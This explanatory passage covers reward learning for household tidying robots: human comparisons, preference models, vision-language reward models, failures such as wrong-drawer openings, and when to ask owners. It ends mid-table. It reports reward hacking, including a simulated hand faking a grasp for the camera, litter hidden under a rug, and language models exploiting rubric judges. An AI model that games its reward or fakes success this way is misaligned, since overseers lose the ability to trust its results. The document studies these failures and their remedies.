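On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons of video clips nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. On one task, a four-legged robot learned better from people than from a program that chose the clip with the higher real reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and standing upright turned out to be a useful intermediate reward.

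Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, agents seldom pass another car by chance. People favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than an agent trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

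The researchers then tried behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results from video. They also found that feedback has to continue during training, because agents otherwise exploit gaps in the learned reward.

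These experiments show that a reward that is hard to write can be easy to learn. They are weaker evidence that this holds for tidying, because people seldom disagree about whether a robot has done a backflip. A two-second clip of an arm lifting a mug doesn't show whether the room ends up tidy, so the owner would need to compare longer recordings or finished rooms.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

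Even unlimited data can fit more than one reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Ng and Russell recognised this kind of ambiguity in 2000. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much of it remains for each kind of data. The table simplifies some of their results.

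| Unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Everything except which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by someone whose errors follow the exponential rule | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of clips by someone whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
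| Comparisons of clips by someone who never makes an error | In general, how much better one clip is than another |

A person who makes errors provides more information than one who doesn't, because people make more errors when two options are close in value. The error rate therefore shows how far apart the options are. Suppose an owner who never makes errors ranks a clean room with the vase intact first, an untouched room second, and a clean room with a broken vase last. Values of 10, 9.5 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 5 and 0. With a 10% chance of breaking the vase, cleaning is worth 9 on average, so the robot should leave the room alone under the first set of values and clean it under the second.

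The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that this is true of most of the data sources they studied as long as the robot stays in the environment where the data came from, but it can fail in a new environment.

Suppose a pilot operates a gripper that drops the vase in 10% of attempts to move it. The intended reward is 0 for holding on and −100 for dropping it, which averages −10 per attempt. A reward of −20 for holding on and +80 for dropping it also averages −10. The pilot would make the same choices under either reward, so no number of demonstrations can show which one is intended. If the company then fits a gripper that slips half the time, moving the vase averages −50 under the intended reward and +30 under the other, so a robot trained on the other reward would move the vase whenever it could.

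Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learning method can't tell such rewards apart, it may learn almost any reward for actions whose results differ between training and use. Comparing clips would settle the vase case, since anyone would prefer the clip in which the vase survives. But the result for clips assumes that people compare every possible event many times and make errors exactly as the model predicts.

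### Mistakes and preferences

People's errors are often systematic. Suppose the owner leaves the mug by the armchair every night. They may like it there, or they may want it in the cupboard and keep forgetting. A program that assumes errors are occasional and random will infer that the owner likes the mug by the armchair, and each further night will strengthen that inference.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair: a reward R, and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

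π = p(R)

Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how that person chooses actions. For example, someone who always does what is best under R behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under −R. So an owner who keeps the mug by the armchair might like it there, or might hate it there and always choose the worst action for that preference. Watching the owner in other rooms wouldn't settle the question, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

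Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help identify the reward. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A realistic description of the owner, with particular tastes and a habit of forgetting, is longer than these. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives a description of nearly the same length with the opposite preferences.

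Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also accept that existing methods work well on many well-specified problems. They conclude that a program needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

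The same applies to comparisons, because choosing a clip is also behaviour. The 10% error rate in the 2017 experiments was such an assumption, and it covers only random mistakes. The BIRD study's raters systematically gave too much credit to robot arms that only looked well placed, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to give that appearance a high reward.

### Averaging over people

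Training one reward model on several people's choices can also make disagreement look like indifference, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one resident always chooses the room with the mug on the shelf, and the other always chooses the one with the mug by the armchair. If each answers ten times, the shelf gets 10 of the 20 choices, and the difference in reward is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. Residents who didn't care and tossed a coin would give the same result on average. The robot will then put the mug in whichever place is closer, although both residents have firm preferences.

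Uneven splits are also ambiguous. If 60% of choices favour the shelf, the learned reward difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Everyone might slightly prefer the shelf, or six people out of ten might insist on it while the other four insist on the armchair.

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) measured how poorly an average arrangement can suit individual people. They asked 75 people to arrange objects in simulated scenes, including a dining table and an office desk. They used arrangements from 67 of them for training and had the other 8 score the resulting arrangements from 0 to 10 for tidiness by their own standards. An arrangement that put each object at its average position across the training users scored 2.70.

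When the program had to add one missing object to the table, the average position was 15.06 centimetres from where the test user had put the fork and 13.48 centimetres for the knife, but only 1.64 centimetres for the plate. Part of the reason is that left-handed and right-handed people set a table differently.

In another test, people had to divide objects into two lines, either by colour or by shape. Copying a randomly chosen person's arrangement scored 5.88, while averaging everyone's positions scored 2.17. One person's arrangement at least followed a consistent system, which might match the test user's.

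Averages are more useful for objects like the plate. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that a robot looking for an object should consider the resident's habits only if people keep that kind of object in different places. For mugs and forks, the designer could fit a separate reward to each person's choices, but the household would still have to decide whose reward applies to a shared mug.

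### Learning where one household puts things

In most research on personal tidying, the robot learns directly where one person puts each object. A list of placements is simpler than a full reward, but a designer can turn the list into a reward by giving the robot credit for each object in its predicted place.

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, used the method behind film and shopping recommendations. They asked 1,284 people whether they would keep certain pairs of groceries on the same shelf, with "no" counting as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. This gave 37,597 ratings of 179 pairs. Their formula predicts the rating of pair i by person j as

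rating = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average rating, bᵢ is how much higher or lower people rate this pair than other pairs, and bⱼ is how much this person tends to keep things together. The last term multiplies a short list of numbers describing the pair by a matching list describing the person. The program learns both lists by fitting the known ratings.

Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.4 for pancakes and maple syrup. If the pair scores 0.6 on a feature that roughly means "people use these together", and the person's weight on that feature is 0.5, their product adds 0.3 and the prediction becomes 0.7. The program did find a pattern like this, as the pairs most similar to pasta and tomato sauce included pancakes and maple syrup, and cereal and honey. A separate step then divides the objects among the available shelves to fit the predictions as well as possible.

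Kapelyukh and Johns's system, NeatNet, uses a neural network to produce a short list of numbers summarising how someone has arranged a room, then predicts object positions from it. Its arrangements scored 8.76, slightly higher than the 8.51 for exact copies of the users' own examples. The researchers think this is because people place objects a little carelessly and the network smooths out the errors. Only eight people gave scores, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

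Both systems need data from many other people. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) replaced that data with a language model. The user gives a few examples of where things go, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarises these examples as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then applies the rule to new objects.

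The model places objects more accurately when it first summarizes the examples as a rule. Without a summary, it put black socks in the drawer, presumably because the white socks were there. Across 96 written scenarios, it placed 78.5% of new objects correctly without a summary, 91.2% with its own summary, and 97.5% with a summary written by a person.

Wu and colleagues also built a robot that put away 85.0% of 240 objects in real rooms. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot located, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. But the task was easier than tidying a home, because each room had only two to five containers, the researchers had programmed in their positions, and every object belonged in one of them.

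Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, starts with a conversation instead of examples. A language model looks at typical tasks, asks the user up to ten questions about preferences that would affect those tasks, and writes rules. If the robot's accuracy later falls unexpectedly, the model can ask again and revise the rules, but CLIPR keeps a revision only if it does at least as well as the old rules on recent decisions.

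Hyk and Saisubramanian tested TidyBot's method on the Housekeep tidying data too, where it scored 35.5%, compared with CLIPR's 47.8%. The correct answers came from invented preferences, so the test measures whether a method can recover stated tastes, not whether those tastes are realistic. In their study of kitchen decisions with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time on decisions like those in the examples, compared with 69.5% for a method that kept a transcript of the conversation without turning it into rules.

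The table shows how much each method gained from knowing the person's preferences. The second column gives results for predictions that ignored them.

| Study and measure | Ignoring personal preferences | Using them |
|---|---|---|
| Abdo and colleagues, grocery ratings (score from 0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Abdo and colleagues, people whose toys all went in the right boxes | 56–58% | 80% |
| Kapelyukh and Johns, tidiness out of 10 | 2.70 | 8.76 |
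| Wu and colleagues, new objects placed correctly | 45.6% | 91.2% |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian, Housekeep choices | 28.0% | 47.8% |

The result for toys required a lot of information about each person. The 26 toys form 325 pairs, and Abdo and colleagues' program had the person's answers for 300 of them. With 100 answers, it sorted all the toys correctly 55% of the time.

None of these results covers the ticket stub. Abdo and colleagues could predict ratings for an unfamiliar object by finding similar ones in online shops' product categories, but this failed for a toy torch because nothing in the categories was similar enough. Shops don't list used tickets. TidyBot might have a rule that paper goes in the recycling, in which case it would put the stub there with the receipts.

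Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, let the robot decide not to place an object by adding "unplaced" to the list of possible surfaces. They train a small model on how each person has arranged each room, and when that model is unsure, a language model decides. Their test has 5,784 scenarios with ten types of resident, from one who displays nearly everything to one who leaves 72% of objects unplaced. A language model generated the residents and their choices, and nobody checked them against real people's preferences.

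### Whether language models have solved the problem

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people live, which may seem to make all this work unnecessary. A designer could tell a robot to tidy the room and have a language model interpret the request or score the robot's rollouts. Guided by the model's common sense, the robot would protect the phone, throw out the candy wrapper and leave the Lego car alone.

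That is largely right for the wrapper and the phone, because most people would agree on what to do with each, and a language model can learn this from text. Even in 2023, Wu and colleagues found that their model chose sensible places without any information about the user, but only 45.6% of its choices were the places that user had in mind.

Newer models don't remove this difficulty. Hyk and Saisubramanian's 28.0% figure without personal information is an average over four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Better general knowledge wouldn't have helped much, because several answers were reasonable and only the user's preferences determined which was correct.

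Common sense is also only part of how people decide where things go. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes organising preferences using four considerations: common sense, practicality, habit and keeping related things together. Collin and Ayub add that some people organise by feeling, displaying the things they love and keeping everything else out of sight. In such a home, the stub might belong in the middle of the mantelpiece.

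In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) say that current models can't reliably tell from an object's appearance who owns it or how the owner uses it. They include emotional value among the personal facts a household robot may need to know. Their system asks the owner for such facts, and the owner wears smart glasses that show the robot what the owner is handling.

A language model with access to the owner's messages and photographs might work out that the stub came from a memorable concert. This would be better than examining the stub alone, and robots that remember a household's conversations could already do some of it. But the model would be learning about this owner from evidence the owner had left, as the placement systems do, and it would miss any keepsake the owner had never mentioned.

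A robot may also learn what people want but not act on it. Han and colleagues' models often didn't act on the value the researchers told them to put first, even when they correctly identified which actions served it. Likewise, a tidying robot could recognise a keepsake and still bin it if training had rewarded it for clearing the floor.

Using the language model's judgement as the reward would let the robot learn from the model's knowledge. The designer would still have to decide what information the model gets, whose preferences it applies, and how it weighs a clear floor against a lost keepsake.

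The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the field pays far too little attention to what the reward should be. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he observes that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on choosing it and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants researchers to study which kinds of reward could make an agent care about people, starting with how the human brain's rewards lead to compassion and respect for norms.

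Byrnes's essay is a short pitch without experiments, and it concerns future agents with general intelligence that learn mainly by reinforcement. One commenter replied that language models need this research too, because developers now train them partly on rewards that another model produces by interpreting a written specification. Byrnes treats reward design as an open research problem that more human feedback would not solve by itself.

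In the essay's main example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when someone detects the lie. The first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous. The same problem affects a reward learned from people. In the example room, a person who compares two videos can't see under the rug. If one robot bins the litter and the other hides it under the rug, the two floors look equally clean, and a reward model trained on that person's choices will learn to give both robots the same score.

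## Training a robot against a learned reward

A robot that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts at a task, and few owners would grade them all. A visual reward model can grade them instead. It takes camera frames and a written instruction, such as "put the phone on the shelf", and returns a number for how far the robot got or how likely it is to have succeeded. Training then uses that number as the reward.

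The reward models in the last section each learned one task or one household's preferences. Researchers now train general ones on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, so that a designer can describe a task in a sentence instead of writing a reward formula. But the robot will also learn any behaviour the model mistakenly scores highly.

### Turning video into a score

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) released two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that take a video of a robot's whole attempt and score it from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed major requirements, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

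The main difficulty was a shortage of recorded failures. Large public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on those could learn to give everything a 5. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure from the successful recordings. They paired some videos with instructions that the robot had not fully carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove counted as partial progress on an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no progress on an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot seemed to stop partway through.

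Adding human-scored recordings of other robots brought the total to 45,072 training examples. Leaving out the invented failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose correct scores had been checked by people. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, had an error of 0.91. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy also varied a lot between robots, and the larger model's average error was 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot.

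Two months later, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, introduced a model that can score an attempt while it is still going on. It looks at eight frames, spread from the start of the attempt to the present, and estimates both the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the correct progress at frame t is simply

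progress = t / T

This makes sense for a job like repacking a cupboard, because the messy frames in the middle of a good demonstration still count as progress.

A failed attempt has no such obvious label, because the robot may get most of the way and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues instead used failures in comparisons, much as researchers use people's choices between clips. The model learns to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure, and others show the right task and a different one. In a third kind, one video runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

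Robometer's training data contained over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. To test the model, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings and measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The score was the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. If there were no ties, Robometer would have ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward 75%. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress, without comparisons, scored 0.31.

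### Results on real robots

Lee and colleagues used their larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks and compared the model with a person who gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
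| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The learned reward did worse than the person's in both tasks, though by only two trials out of 20 for the drawer. Even so, a robot that had nearly always failed to open the drawer usually opened it after training with the learned reward.

In a test on another robot arm, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training, while the smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward produced no improvement. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with another reward model in these tests, so it is unclear how close it would have come to a human grader.

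They also found that RoboReward did worse because it often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success, and the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

### High scores for unfinished work

Robots found errors of this kind well before vision-language models could grade their behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Lang and Forré (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the hand was simulated and that the people judging the videos sometimes believed it had grasped the ball.

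OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Lang and Forré propose a more general remedy, which is to infer what the person believed had happened and treat their feedback as a judgment of that. If the judges thought the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they want it to hold the ball. Similarly, an owner who approves of a floor with litter hidden under the rug probably believes that the litter is in the bin. The proposal is still theoretical, and it requires a good model of what people believe when they watch a robot.

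The problem remains when a vision-language model replaces the person. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used such a model, without extra training, to judge whether a simulated arm had picked up a nut and put it in place. The predicted reward rose as the robot trained, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled an attempt successful when the robot had only picked up the nut.

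Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the robot starts training:

1. Collect a few successful demonstrations (three per task in the simulations) and cut each one off at every step, which gives many short clips of unfinished work and some of finished work.
2. Have the reward model judge every clip.
3. Show a second model some of the mistakes and have it rewrite the instruction.
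4. Keep the new instruction if it scores better, and repeat 100 times.

The score for an instruction is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The weights for the two errors differ so much because a missed success slows learning by withholding a reward the robot should have received, while a false success trains the robot to do the wrong thing.

In a can-moving task, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would have scored 1.000. The search sometimes got stuck on such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the best result.

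The new instructions were mostly more precise, for example by requiring a mug to be fully under the coffee machine. Some were odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because this matched how the model interpreted the picture. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward worked about as well as a success test the researchers defined by hand. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

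A simpler precaution is to count an attempt as a success only when the model is confident that it succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model answering yes or no labelled too many failed attempts as successes. Requiring the model to give "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

Both methods help most when the reward model marks a job as finished too early. Demo2Reward's failure clips all came from the early parts of successful demonstrations, in which the robot was handling the right object. If a designer used it for tidying, the failure clips would show litter that hadn't reached the bin yet, but none would show the robot throwing away a keepsake.

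### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a failure that is harder to notice, because the robot also got better at its task. The robot, a simulated arm, was told to "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeded if that drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further.

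Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-drawer error in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
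| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer was open | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-drawer failures. When the simulator's measure was the reward, the small rise in wrong-drawer failures was well within the margin of error, so the learned reward must have caused the increase in the Robometer runs. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from about 17% to 27% and concluded that training was going well.

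The error also occurred on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues took three of the policies trained with Robometer in simulation and ran them on a real arm for 120 trials in total. The arm opened the correct drawer in 17.5% of trials and made the wrong-drawer error in 24.2%. With the untrained policy, it opened the correct drawer in 10.8% of trials and made the error in 8.3%. With policies trained on the simulator's measure, the rates were 20.0% and 10.0%. The wrong-drawer rate was therefore 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measure. The size of this gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

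Designers also usually check whether a reward model can tell successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer had a 0.850 chance of scoring the success higher. If the failure involved the wrong drawer, the chance was only 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure hid this because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and in most of the other 352 the robot achieved little. Robometer scored successes above those with a probability of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

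(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Raising the threshold for success wouldn't have solved this. Liang and colleagues' training method ends an attempt when Robometer gives success a probability above 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this test, compared with 73% of real successes. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one. It could detect that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the one in the instruction.

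### Why success and failure can rise together

Many training methods penalise the robot for moving too far from its starting policy. The weight of this penalty is usually written β, and a smaller β allows training to change the robot more. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty, the probability of each kind of attempt changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

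The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has to put a phone on a shelf. It succeeds in 20% of attempts, puts a different object on the shelf in 15%, and achieves nothing much in the other 65%. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Reward | Old probability | Old probability × exp(reward / 0.5) | New probability |
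|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | 0.80 | 20% | 0.99 | 38% |
| Wrong object | 0.75 | 15% | 0.67 | 26% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 65% | 0.97 | 37% |

The fourth column adds up to 2.63, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new probabilities, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The reward model correctly scores moving the right object above moving the wrong one, but the robot now moves the wrong object much more often. It also moves the right object more often, and fewer of its attempts achieve little.

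When training changes the robot only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average for all attempts. The average here is about 0.40, so a reward of 0.75 is easily high enough. The numbers for the real reward model were similar. The untrained robot's successes averaged 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts 0.32.

Small differences at the top of the scale matter more with stronger training. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β and adds a case in which the reward model scores the wrong object at 0.85, slightly higher than the right one.

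| β | Wrong object gets 0.75 | Wrong object gets 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% right, 26% wrong | 36% right, 30% wrong |
| 0.1 | 68% right, 31% wrong | 45% right, 55% wrong |
| 0.02 | 94% right, 6% wrong | 10% right, 90% wrong |

In the last column, the success rate more than doubles from its original 20% before collapsing. Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse with one of the two training algorithms they tried, as wrong-drawer failures took over. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer task, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steered the robot's movements.

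The formula only approximates ordinary training, which can also produce behaviour the robot has never shown before. The formula also assumes that the robot can replace any kind of attempt with any other, which isn't always true.

### Predicting the problem before training

The formula uses only the old probabilities and the rewards, so a designer can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, where a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The untrained robot chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy meant not stacking the correct cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the rewards for those two outcomes.

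Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions. When the decoy, a cube of a similar red, was there, stacking it scored 0.67 on average and stacking the right cube scored 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make this error more common, and it rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. They predicted no increase for two other arrangements, one with the cubes swapped and one that also used a blue decoy. In both, the error fell from 18% to zero, and the robot stacked the right cube in more than 80% of attempts.

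They recommend a check with four steps:

1. Run the untrained robot on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check was right in all nine main studies, although two of those predictions were made after training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

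An owner could do the same for the example room. If the reward model gives 0.7 to attempts in which the robot bins a keepsake and 0.4 to the average attempt, training will probably lead to more lost keepsakes, even if perfect tidying scores 0.9. The check can only detect errors that the untrained robot already makes. The person labelling the videos must also be able to recognise them, and a stranger would label a binned ticket stub as a success because they wouldn't know it was a keepsake.

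### Repairing the reward

When the check rejects a reward, training more gently only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that their reward model, Robometer, scored. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene, moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't mention, the new frames showed that drawer closed, so there was little to reward.

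On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. Training on this repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, close to the results with the simulator's own measure. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, compared with 24.2% with the original reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot stopped stacking the decoy altogether, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

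Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back didn't help. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object had moved didn't help either, because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

The repair works because the instruction names one object. Given "Put the phone on the shelf", the program can leave the phone where the robot put it and reset everything else. For "Tidy the room", someone would first have to list what the robot should move, which brings back the question of the ticket stub. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over the vase on its way to the shelf, the program stands the vase up again before the reward model evaluates the room, so a designer would need a separate penalty for knocking things over.

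### Why a low error is not enough

These results may seem to conflict with a finding in the RoboReward study. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. They concluded that a reward model's accuracy on recordings it hasn't seen is a useful guide to how well it will train a robot.

Prediction error is useful for choosing between reward models, but a low error doesn't guarantee that the chosen model is safe to train on. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. In Luo and colleagues' summary, a low prediction error need not mean low regret after training.

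A reward model with a low average error can still lead to high regret. Suppose a designer tests a reward model on 1,000 recordings. In 999 of them, the robot cleans the floor reasonably well, and the model correctly gives each a reward of 0.9. In the last one, the robot hides the litter under the rug. The correct reward is 0, but the model gives 1. The average error is only 0.001, yet a robot that maximises the learned reward will always hide the litter, and its regret is 0.9 per attempt.

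The amount of that regret depends on how strongly the robot is trained. If the robot initially hides the litter in 1 of 1,000 attempts, the reweighting formula gives a new rate of about 0.3% with β = 0.1 and about 96% with β = 0.01. The test measured the model's error on the robot's initial behaviour, but strong training produces mostly the behaviour the model scored wrongly. A designer therefore needs to keep collecting and labelling new attempts as the robot's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues did this with people's comparisons.

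### Written criteria for language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem with tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice. One common solution is to write a list of weighted criteria for each question and have another model judge which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. The best version showed the judge the criteria but let it choose the overall score. It did up to 31% better than the 1-to-10 ratings on HealthBench, a test based on medical conversations, and up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general ones.

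Models can learn to exploit such lists too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical criteria with a weak judge and had a stronger judge grade the same answers. The weak judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Using a stronger judge for training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when shown the criteria, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when not shown them. The later answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and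 less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, probably because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. A list of criteria for a tidy room would probably have the same imbalance, with many entries for things to put away and few for things to leave alone.

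## Deciding when to ask and when to leave an object alone

Every reward function described so far, whether written by a designer or learned by a program, gives the robot one fixed score for binning a ticket stub. The designer may be unsure what that score should be, but the robot acts as if it were certain. The designer can instead give the robot several possible reward functions, with a probability for each. Two are enough for the stub, one in which it is rubbish and binning it earns 1 point, and another in which it is a keepsake and binning it loses 100.

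This makes little difference to a robot that can't find out anything more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average over several possible rewards is the same as maximising a single reward equal to their average. If the stub has a 5% chance of being a keepsake, the average score for binning it is 0.95 − 5, or −4.05, and the designer could have written that number into a fixed reward. The two approaches differ once the robot can ask, because the owner's answer shows which of the two possible rewards is right. Under a fixed reward, the answer can't change any score, so asking only wastes time.

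### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose it costs 0.2 points to set the stub aside on a shelf, because of the clutter, and 0.5 to interrupt the owner with a question. After the answer, the robot bins a worthless stub for 1 point or puts a keepsake where the owner wants it for 0. If p is the chance that the stub is a keepsake, the average scores are:

Bin: (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

Ask: (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − p

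Set aside: −0.2

Binning beats asking only if p is below 0.5%. Asking beats setting the stub aside as long as p is below 70%.

| Chance of a keepsake | Bin | Ask | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 5% | −4.05 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 50% | −49.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 90% | −89.90 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

Of the 100 identical stubs, 5 are keepsakes. Binning all 100 loses 405 points, and setting them all aside loses 20. Asking about each one gains 45, because the owner knows which stubs are keepsakes and the camera images don't show this.

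The penalties are invented, so it matters how much the result depends on them. If the penalties are L for losing a keepsake, q for asking a question and s for setting the object aside, asking is best when p, the probability that the object is a keepsake, lies between q/L and 1 + s − q.

| Change to the costs | Bin | Ask | Set aside |
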